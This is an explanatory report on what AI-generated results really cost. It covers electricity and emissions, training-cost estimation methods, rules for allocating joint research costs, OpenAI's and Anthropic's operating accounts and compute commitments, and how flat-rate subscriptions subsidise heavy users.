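Special tariffs can protect other customers by charging a data centre for the equipment built to serve it. They also deal with the risk that a data centre never uses the power it asked for, or closes long before the cost of the lines has been recovered. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A tariff like this works well for the cost of local lines, but it can't stop demand from raising the price in a regional capacity auction,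 which other customers also pay.

### Emissions

The electricity bill also leaves out most of the damage from burning fuel to generate the power. Hausfather uses the American average of 341 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh. Sustainable AI Group's default is 640 grams, which assumes the data centre runs on its own gas generators. Hausfather reports that nearly three quarters of the generation planned at American data-centre sites is gas-fired.

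At 0.6 kWh per million tokens, those rates give 205 and 384 grams. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. By that estimate, a million output tokens cause about 4 cents of damage on the average grid and 7 cents on gas, while the electricity costs 4.8 cents. For a run that generates a billion output tokens, the electricity would cost about $48, the damage would be $39 to $73, and the list price at Astra's rate would be $50,000.

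The emissions could be higher or lower than this, depending on where the data centre is and what power plants are built to supply it. Hausfather estimates that running on largely clean power would cut his footprint by about 90%. Companies that buy renewable energy often subtract it from their reported emissions, as Google does in its figures for Gemini. That is fair if the purchase led to a new wind or solar farm, but a purchase reduces emissions much less if the farm would have been running anyway.

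## How much of the training cost belongs to one result?

The list prices of the leading models probably cover the cost of serving an answer several times over, and part of the difference pays for creating the model. Including that expense in the cost of one proof requires estimating what the model cost to create and deciding how much of the total to assign to the proof. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or four, but the choice of how to divide the total can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

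### Three ways to price a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used three methods to estimate costs. They applied the first two to models released between late 2015 and 2023 that were among the ten largest of their time by training computation.

The first method counts the hardware value that the run uses up, plus electricity. New chips give about 38% more performance per dollar each year, so Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip already in use loses about 28% of its value a year. For a run of a few months, this gives

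hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 0.32 is the natural logarithm of 1.38 and is the rate at which the chip is losing value at the start of the run. A run of 10 million chip-hours on new H100s that cost $31,000 each, including servers and networking, has a hardware cost of about $11.4 million. If the chips are a year old, each is worth about $22,500 and the hardware cost falls to $8.3 million. Electricity adds a little under $1 million.

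The second method multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price. At $2 per chip-hour, the same run costs $20 million. Cottier and colleagues found that this method gave costs about twice as high as the first, on average. They think these estimates are usually too high, because the largest developers own their chips or have private agreements with cloud companies.

The third method adds the cost of experiments and staff. It needs more information, so Cottier and colleagues used it for only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the computing in the final run by 1.2 to 4 (median 2.2) to cover failed attempts, smaller trial models and testing. The developers of OPT-175B, for example, had estimated their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. For staff, they took the number of contributors each company listed and estimated how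 much of their time the project took and what they earned.

| Part of the development cost | Share of the total |
| --- | ---: |
| Chips, servers and networking | 47% to 64% |
| Research staff, including company shares | 29% to 49% |
| Electricity | 2% to 6% |

Without the company shares, staff made up 19% to 33%.

The estimated cost of GPT-4 depends on what the estimate includes. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The final training run used about $40 million in hardware value and electricity, and all the development work together used up about $90 million of hardware value.

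The true cost of a run on GPUs could be from 0.3 to 4 times the first method's estimate. Cottier and colleagues could check that method against very few models. Going by Meta's log for OPT-175B, the final run cost $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the first method $700,000. Neither method includes the cost of buying training data, and the first also leaves out the data-centre building and the cost of borrowing.

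By the first method, the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth has probably been somewhat slower since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the highest training cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. It has therefore about doubled each year, whereas growth by a factor of 2.4 a year would have raised it 18-fold. However, the estimates cover only some models, so the most expensive run may be missing.

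GPT-4.5's training run is one of the best-documented recent runs. Epoch AI directly estimated ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run, and assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 H100s, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with every input at the low end of its range and $1.2 billion with every input at the high end.

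### The final run and the research behind it

All these estimates start from the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, the company does experiments at various sizes, tests ideas that don't work, generates artificial training data, and trains whole models that it never sells. Research compute is the total computing used for all of this, including the final runs.

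OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that went to final training runs of released models, mostly GPT-4.5.

The total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of an expense that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it, which brings training and research compute together to $5 billion. Assuming three years would have made this $6 billion, and assuming no spreading would have made it $4 billion.

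For the models other than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI first estimated the number of arithmetic operations in the run, called FLOP (floating-point operations), and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Suppose a run takes 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the run takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. If utilisation is between 15% and 35% and the price is between $1.50 and $3, the cost is between $12 million and $56 million, even when the number of operations is known exactly.

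Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to disclose their research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same formula to compare them with OpenAI:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share that went to final runs |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
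| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research total still includes work on those models. Z.ai's share may be too high because its total covers only computing bought from other companies, not research on its own machines.

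Even the highest of these shares is below the range that Cottier and colleagues' third method implies. Their factor of 1.2 to 4 would put the final run at 25% to 83% of the computing. That factor covers only work towards one particular model, while a company's research compute also goes to basic research and to models it never releases. A cost estimate that multiplies the cost of the final run by two or three therefore probably still misses most of what the company spent on research.

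### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case of mistaking the cost of a final training run for the whole cost involves DeepSeek's V3, the model from which the company developed R1. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2024 technical report that training V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. After R1 came out in January 2025, commentators widely repeated that figure as the cost of building a leading AI model. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

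The arithmetic was sound, and DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Rents of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour would put the run between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, which is still very cheap. The mistake was to compare DeepSeek's figure with American companies' total spending. A fair comparison is with another final run at rental prices, such as the $390 million for GPT-4.5. On that basis V3 was still about 70 times cheaper, though it was also a smaller model.

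If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as of OpenAI's, V3 would account for about $58 million of that compute. With MiniMax's share, it would account for about $25 million. Both estimates are rough because the shares describe a year of a company's work, not a single model. Buying the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used is a separate kind of cost, and would have come to about $63 million at the mid-2025 price of an H100.

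Some of the research behind a cheap model may also have happened at other companies. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn from the leaders' publications or train on their models' answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. A follower should therefore need fewer experiments, and final runs should be a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

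### Four rules for dividing the cost

Suppose the cost of creating a model is known exactly. In the invented example from the start, a company spends $900 million on a model's training, research and staff, and sells 100 trillion output tokens at $10 per million. A proof takes 100 billion of those tokens, which cost $400,000 to serve. Now let the customer use a batch discount and pay half price, or $500,000. Here are four ways to charge the $900 million:

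| Rule | Share of the $900 million | Added to the proof | Total cost of the proof |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Nothing, because training is sunk | 0% | $0 | $400,000 |
| Share of tokens | 0.1% | $900,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.05% | $450,000 | $850,000 |
| Everything to the first result | 100% | $900,000,000 | $900,400,000 |

Charging the proof none of the training cost is right when deciding whether to run it. But if every answer is charged this way, their costs add up to $400 million, and the other $900 million is not assigned to any answer. A company that set every price by this rule would go bankrupt.

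Splitting the training cost by tokens accounts for the full $900 million, but the proof's share depends on which tokens are counted. The example counts only output. Suppose customers also send 20 input tokens for every output token, while the proof, which is mostly reasoning, uses only one input token per output token. The proof then accounts for 200 billion of 2,100 trillion tokens, and its share drops from $900,000 to about $86,000. Cached input takes far less chip time than output, so counting all tokens equally charges too much to coding agents and too little to proofs. Splitting the cost by chip time would be better, but outsiders can't see how much chip time each use takes.

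Allocating the training cost by revenue avoids having to compare input with output, because the prices already weight them. It also assigns more of the cost to the work customers value most. But it can't show whether a price is high enough, because the calculation uses that price. If the company doubled the price of batch work, the proof's share of the $900 million would nearly double, even though the company had spent nothing more.

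The share also depends heavily on the date. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures include serving as well as research. A proof that brought in $500,000 would be assigned about $1.26 million of these costs at the first ratio and $240,000 at the second.

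Charging the full training cost to the first result makes sense when a company trains a model for one purpose and would not have trained it otherwise. The rule gives odd figures for a general model, where the first proof would cost $900.4 million and an identical one the next morning would cost $400,000. OpenAI published ten solutions in one paper, and under this rule their costs would depend on which one the model finished first.

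### Adding research in proportion to inference

Outsiders rarely know how many tokens a model will produce over its life. They can roughly estimate a result's share of the training cost from a company's totals, by assigning the same amount of research compute to each dollar of inference. In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, or about $2.80 on research compute for every dollar of inference. This allocates the cost by chip time, using dollars as a proxy for hours.

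The ratio varies between companies. Epoch AI has compiled figures for three others:

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research per dollar of inference | Added to a proof that costs $400,000 to serve |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.80 | $1.1 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.50 | $0.6 million |
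| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $3.70 | $1.5 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $20 | $8.1 million |

Z.ai's ratio is so high because it had few customers, so a proof from its model would look expensive for reasons unrelated to the proof. The Anthropic figures are second-hand. Epoch AI took the cost of inference to be the 60% of revenue left after a reported gross margin of 40%. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also reports that research cost more than inference. Research took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and less than a third went to serving customers, which means Anthropic spent more than $1.50 on research per dollar of inference.

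OpenAI's $2.80 may also be too high because it leaves out the computing Microsoft paid for when it ran OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that before 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from sales through cloud partners and none of the computing, while Anthropic records all of both. The ratio would be $1.40 if Microsoft had spent as much on inference with OpenAI's models as OpenAI did, though it probably spent less. Before any adjustment for Microsoft, uncertainty about research spending puts the ratio between $2.20 and $3.30.

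Anthropic put the API cost of the HAWK attack at about $100,000. If the gross margin was 70%, serving the tokens would have cost about $30,000, and applying Anthropic's 2025 ratio adds about $45,000 for research compute. The $75,000 total is below the API price, but it leaves out pay for research staff, which was a large part of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied.

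### Why no division is the correct one

Training is a joint cost of everything the model is used for. The run would have been just as long if nobody had ever used the model for email, so better records would not settle which rule to use for dividing the cost among results.

The facts do limit how much of the cost to assign to the proof. The charge should be at least $400,000, which is what the company would save by not running the proof, because otherwise other customers would be paying for part of it. It should be at most $900.4 million, the cost of training the model and producing only the proof, because otherwise whoever pays for the proof would also be paying for other people's answers. Economists call charges within these limits subsidy-free. Every rule in the first table meets this test, since charging nothing for training gives the lower limit and charging all of it to the first result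 gives the upper one.

Game theory offers a rule that sounds fairer, the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It charges each user the cost their arrival would add if the model's users arrived one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. The first user adds $900 million, and the rest add only their serving costs. Each of n users comes first in 1/n of the orders, so each pays $900 million ÷ n toward training.

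If a $900 million training cost is split equally among users, the proof's share depends on what counts as a user, and nothing about the training run determines that. The share is $450 million if the proof is one user and everything else the model does is another, but $900 if the mathematician is one of a million customers.

Some training costs do belong to one kind of result. If a company spends an extra $30 million on training with maths problems only because it wants to prove theorems, the $30 million belongs to the maths results as a group. The extra training may also make the model better at writing code, in which case part of the $30 million is a joint cost.

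An estimate of full cost should therefore state its rule, and preferably show the result under another one.

### When the model is not on sale

Dividing the training cost by tokens or revenue assumes that customers use the model. Several of the most striking results have come from models that companies had not released. Suppose the company in the example does not release its $900 million model and generates one trillion tokens with it, 100 billion of them for the proof. The proof used 10% of the tokens, so its share of the training cost is $90 million. Dividing by revenue gives no answer, because there is no revenue.

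If the company releases the model three months later and sells 100 trillion tokens, the proof's share of the training cost falls a hundredfold, to about $900,000, although the proof itself has not changed. The full cost is even harder to forecast if the company never releases that model but uses what it learned in a later one.

It helps to ask what the company would have done without the proof. If it was training the model anyway, for products it meant to sell, the proof added only its serving cost, or the sales the company gave up to run it. If it trained the model mainly to solve hard problems and win publicity, the training cost belongs to the solved problems as a group. Both may be true, and companies rarely explain their motives in enough detail for outsiders to tell.

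In-house results can also lead to double counting. A company that tries a new model on famous problems may well record the tokens as research compute, because it is testing the model. OpenAI's ratio of $2.80 spreads all research compute, including any used for proofs, over the tokens that customers use. Adding $2.80 for every dollar the proof cost to serve therefore gives the proof a share of research costs when its own cost has already been assigned to customers.

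### When this year's research builds next year's model

The ratio also compares research and inference spending in the same year, though the two usually concern different models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 and released it in early 2025. The model cost about $390 million, most of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, but it served no customers that year. People using ChatGPT in 2024 were using models that OpenAI had paid for earlier, when it spent much less.

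Matching each dollar of inference with the earlier research that made it possible gives a lower ratio, by an amount that depends on the delay. OpenAI's total compute spending has grown about three times a year, as Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates. If its research compute grew at the same rate, the ratios for 2024 are:

| Delay between research and use | Research per dollar of inference |
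| --- | ---: |
| None | $2.80 |
| Three months | $2.10 |
| Six months | $1.60 |
| One year | $0.90 |

Denain and Wu match research spending to released models using a three-month delay, but much of the basic research behind a model is surely older than that.

The case for using the higher, same-year figure is that a company would lose its customers if it stopped doing research. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue. A model therefore has only a short time to earn back its training cost, and research on the next one is needed to keep sales up, much like maintenance. On this view, customers should pay for the research done in the same year.

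Maintenance keeps a machine as good as it was, but much of this research aims at a far better model. A proof found in 2024 got no benefit from a model that OpenAI was still building, so spending on that model is more relevant to the company's future than to the cost of the proof. The delayed figure is therefore the better choice for a particular result, even though the length of the delay is uncertain. The delayed and undelayed figures differ only because spending is growing. If research compute levelled off at $5 billion a year and inference stayed at $1.8 billion, every row of the table would show $2.80.

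## Do the companies' revenues cover their costs?

A company's accounts offer a shortcut to the full cost of a result, because they already contain every part of it, from chips and electricity to salaries and marketing. Dividing a period's operating costs by its revenue gives the amount the company spent for each dollar it took in. That ratio can then scale up a price:

cost ratio = total operating cost ÷ revenue

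full cost ≈ price paid × cost ratio

The company in the invented example spends $1.3 billion over the model's life and takes in $1 billion, a ratio of 1.3. The $1 million proof therefore has a full cost of $1.3 million, as before. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many tokens the company sold or how long it trained the model.

The shortcut works less well if the customer gets a batch discount and pays $500,000. It then gives a full cost of $650,000, because it assumes that tokens sold at half price also cost half as much to serve. Allocating only the $900 million in proportion to revenue gave $850,000.

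### The ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, so OpenAI's costs include whatever profit Microsoft made on those sales.

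Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and added third-quarter results in November.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Operating cost | Cost per dollar of revenue |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion loss | $34.0 billion | $2.60 |
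| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | $6.4 billion | $1.36 |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | $10.6 billion | $0.92 |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $17.5 billion | $1.03 |

For the first half of 2026 as a whole, Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.286 billion, a ratio of 1.04.

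The two companies' ratios are for different years, which explains part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill for 2025 was about $6.8 billion. Its revenue that year was $4.6 billion, so computing cost about $1.48 per dollar of revenue, before salaries or marketing. OpenAI's ratio for 2026 may also be well below 2.60.

Anthropic's ratio changes quickly because it contracts for most of its computing long before it knows how much it will sell. In the second quarter, its computing costs rose 64% and its revenue rose 144%. In the third quarter, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, its computing costs rose 77% and its revenue rose 47%.

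Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss came mainly from buying $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was about half of the quarter's computing bill. If Anthropic paid 50% more than its long-term rates, the same capacity on long-term contracts would have cost about $1.7 billion less, and the company would have made a profit of $1.1 billion. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without that charge, the ratio of costs to revenue would have been 0.92, the same as in the second quarter.

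### How Anthropic's computing divides

Anthropic's $17.0 billion of operating costs in the first half of 2026 included $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Published accounts conflict on how that $8.945 billion divides between customers and research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $2.4 billion for the tokens that customers used and $9.7 billion for research computing, which add up to about $3.2 billion more than the $8.945 billion.

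Computing cost about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, 64% more than in the first. That implies about $3.4 billion for the first quarter and about $9 billion for the half-year, so the total looks right.

The $2.4 billion also has support. It fits Downing's report that less than a third of the computing bill went to serving customers. It also fits the headline of Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, since $2.4 billion is about 15% of revenue. That leaves the $9.7 billion as the doubtful figure. It may be Anthropic's whole research budget, including researchers' pay. If so, research computing cost about $6.5 billion and the first half divides like this:

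| Cost, January to June 2026 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | $0.15 |
| Research and other computing | $6.5 billion | $0.40 |
| Staff, marketing and everything else | $8.0 billion | $0.49 |
| Total | $17.0 billion | $1.04 |

On these figures, customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. This agrees with outside estimates that put list prices at several times the serving cost, and it is better evidence than any of them because Anthropic knows what it pays for its chips and how many tokens they produce. Anthropic may record free users' computing as a marketing expense, as some software companies do, in which case the $2.4 billion covers only paying customers.

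Anthropic priced the HAWK attack at about $100,000. At the averages in the table, serving the tokens would have cost $15,000 and the attack's share of research computing would be $40,000. The total of $55,000 is less than the $75,000 estimated from older figures for the margin and the research ratio. But the accounts also include staff, marketing and other costs, which that estimate left out. These add $49,000, bringing the full cost to about $104,000, almost the same as the $100,000 token bill.

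A company with a margin of 80% or 85% can still make an operating loss. Anthropic's margin leaves out the cost of training its models (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*).

### Why net losses are so much larger

Headlines often use the net loss, which was $104.0 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026 and $60.4 billion for OpenAI in 2025. Putting those losses into the ratio would imply that Anthropic spent $4.13 for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI $5.62.

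Most of Anthropic's net loss, $94.3 billion, comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and from similar contracts. Suppose investors lend a company $1 billion in exchange for a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value. The company owes them shares worth $3 billion, so it must record a $2 billion loss under accounting rules. It has paid no cash, and its chips cost the same to run. The loss grows as investors value the company more highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes have in effect already been converted into shares.

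Operating cost excludes these charges, so it is the better basis for the cost of an answer. It also excludes investment income. Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest over the nine months, more than its $1.3 billion operating loss. That interest was earned on investors' money and doesn't make an answer cheaper to produce.

### Should stock pay count?

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which excludes the costs of pay in company shares and the donation charge. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives this profit as $1.62 billion for the first half, or 10 cents per dollar of revenue. Excluding those costs lowers the ratio of costs to revenue from 1.04 to 0.90. Sacra gives an adjusted margin of 15% for the third quarter, which implies a ratio of 0.85.

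The unadjusted figure is a better measure of the full cost of a result. Employees accept shares in place of salary, and a company that stopped granting them would have to pay more cash to keep its researchers. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each ends up owning a smaller part of the company. The donation charge is also a real expense, but it is unusual and has little to do with producing answers, so it makes sense to leave it out when comparing quarters.

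These items largely explain how a company with an operating loss can bring in cash. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, according to Sacra. The adjusted figures appear to exclude about $5.4 billion of share pay and donations. Adding that and the $2.4 billion of interest back to a $1.3 billion loss gives about $6.5 billion.

### Free users and future models

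The ratio assigns paying customers some costs that came from other people's use. OpenAI's $34 billion, for example, includes the computing for free users. Whether a mathematician who buys tokens through the API should bear a share of that expense depends on why OpenAI serves free users. If it does so to win subscribers, the expense should be counted as a cost of subscriptions. The ratio of 2.60 is therefore probably too high for a proof bought through the API, but the reported figures aren't detailed enough to correct it.

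The ratio also includes the full cost of research on models that customers can't use yet. Without research computing, Anthropic's ratio for the first half would have been 0.64. That understates the full cost, since Anthropic needs new models to keep its customers, but 1.04 somewhat overstates it, because much of the research is for a larger business than Anthropic has now.

People who argue that frontier AI sells near or above cost can point to these figures. Anthropic covered its operating costs in one quarter and nearly covered them in the next, while paying for research on its next models. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) draws that conclusion from reading the whole filing but warns about the next couple of years. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable and notes that it has spent very little of the $141 billion it raised.

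The argument is weaker for OpenAI. Even if free users and future research accounted for half of its 2025 costs, the ratio would still have been 1.30.

### The bills still to come

Critics reply that Anthropic's largest costs do not yet appear in its accounts, because it records no expense for machines it has not received. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November put its computing commitments at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

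Press totals for the October filing were lower and differed widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave the figure in its title, Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts, and Kahn counted up to $750 billion by including leases of chips. The totals also mix firm and cancellable commitments. According to Tully, Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum that Anthropic owes Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) whether or not it uses the capacity. Even that money is due only as the three companies deliver the capacity.

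Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. Anthropic's computing bill is now running at close to $40 billion a year, as You estimates, so the commitments due are nearly 1.8 times the current rate. Suppose all $70.7 billion counts as an expense in that year. Suppose too that other costs stay at their third-quarter level without the donation charge, about $23 billion a year. Total costs would then be about $93 billion, and the ratio would depend on how fast revenue grows:

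| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Cost per dollar of revenue |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | $68 billion | $1.38 |
| 10% | $87 billion | $1.08 |
| 20% | $109 billion | $0.85 |
| 30% | $136 billion | $0.68 |

Anthropic would need to grow about 13% a quarter to break even, and it grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026. The calculation is rough because staff costs will surely rise and faster growth might again require Anthropic to buy short-term computing at high prices. Some of the payments will also be for equipment whose cost Anthropic spreads over several years.

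The later years are harder to judge. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to fall before the end of 2030. Even if that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027, more than three times the total operating costs of the first nine months of 2026.

Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised to spend. Kahn reports that they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue as of June 2026. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in the filing, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Williams thinks demand for its coding tool and other products may be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay what it has promised. Mowshowitz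 expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Price cuts would hurt the companies' finances more than slower growth, because they reduce revenue without reducing costs. If Anthropic had charged 10% less for the same tokens in the first half of 2026, its ratio of costs to revenue would have been 1.16 instead of 1.04. The company lists lower token prices among its risks and already offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

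### Whether today's accounts understate the cost

The size of the commitments doesn't make a 2026 answer more expensive, because the cost of machines that arrive in 2028 belongs to the answers those machines will produce. Critics have a stronger case about two other effects.

When demand outruns supply, a company's machines stay busy and it can keep prices high, so the ratio looks unusually good. Anthropic's computing costs were more than $1.40 per dollar of revenue in the last quarter of 2025, 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third. The second-quarter ratio alone would therefore be a poor guide to what tokens cost over a model's life. The nine-month figure of 1.04 is more reliable, though it too comes from a period of shortage.

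The move from renting cloud services to leasing equipment may also lower reported operating costs. Cloud computing fees count entirely as operating costs. Under US accounting rules, a company that leases equipment on terms close to a purchase splits the payments into depreciation, which is an operating cost, and interest, which is not. If Anthropic treats its $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom this way and the interest rate is 8%, about $32 billion of the payments, or a fifth, would be interest. A ratio based on operating costs would leave out this interest, so ratios for later years should add it back.

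## Who pays when prices fall short of costs?

When a buyer pays less than an answer costs, another customer, an investor, a supplier or a taxpayer covers the difference. These kinds of support, often grouped together as "subsidised AI", differ greatly in their effects. One kind cuts some buyers' prices by more than 95%, while tax breaks are worth 1% or 2% of a list price. Other support leaves the price unchanged and only determines who loses money if the AI company fails.

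### Light users and heavy users

A flat-rate plan charges the same monthly fee however much the subscriber uses, up to a limit. The provider makes money on it only if most subscribers stay far below the limit.

To test how much use the limits allow, SemiAnalysis bought one of each plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks until it had used up the weekly allowance, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. TechSpot reports that the test found a $200 monthly plan provided up to $14,000 of tokens at API prices with ChatGPT Pro and roughly $8,000 with Claude Max. Many people had believed the figure was about $2,000. The table assumes, as SemiAnalysis does, that serving tokens costs about a quarter of their list price.

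| $200 monthly plan | Full use at API prices | Cost to serve | Share of the limit that the fee covers |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| ChatGPT Pro | $14,000 | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| Claude Max | $8,000 | $2,000 | 10% |

Suppose 100 people subscribe to ChatGPT Pro at $200 each, and five of them exhaust the limit. Serving those five costs $17,500 of the $20,000 in fees. The remaining $2,500 is about $26 for each of the other 95 subscribers, enough to serve roughly $105 of tokens at list price. The plan breaks even only if those 95 use no more than that on average, which means they pay $200 for tokens they could have bought for about $105 or less.

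Coding agents have made this balance harder to keep. Arize cites a Microsoft Research finding that agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens on a coding task as a standard query does. Even so, OpenAI's gross margin across subscriptions and API sales rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Customers as a whole therefore more than covered the cost of serving them in 2025, though that was before agent use surged in 2026.

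*AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, concludes from the same test that Anthropic subsidises its customers by up to 40 times and OpenAI subsidises its customers by up to 70 times. Those figures are the list price of the tokens divided by the fee, which assumes that the tokens cost their list price to serve. If serving costs a quarter of list price, the factors fall to 10 and 17.5. The post finds that ratio implausible, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that serving took only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a fully used Claude Max plan would cost about $1,200 to serve, six times the fee.

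The post also mentions estimates that AI companies spend $8 to $14 for each dollar of revenue. That range roughly fits a subscriber who uses the full allowance, but it can't be right for a whole company, since even OpenAI spent only $2.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025.

Subscriptions save heavy users a lot of money. Someone who uses all of the ChatGPT Pro limit pays about 1.4% of list price, and someone who uses all of the Claude Max limit pays 2.5%. Simon Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user, got $2,180 of tokens in 30 days from two $100 plans (Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*). A mathematician who finds a proof on a subscription may therefore pay a few dollars for work that would cost several hundred at list price.

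### Tighter limits and usage billing

Providers spent much of 2026 reducing this subsidy, mostly for businesses. In April GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paused new sign-ups for individual plans of its coding assistant Copilot and tightened their limits. Willison explains that Copilot had charged per request, so a long agent session could count the same as a short question. Internal documents quoted in *AI's Affordability Crisis* show that Copilot's weekly running cost had nearly doubled since January.

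Anthropic and OpenAI moved their large customers to API prices. The head of one small company told reporters that its spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic switched it to token billing in May. If its usage stayed the same, it had been paying about a seventh of the per-token price. Uber now caps each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool.

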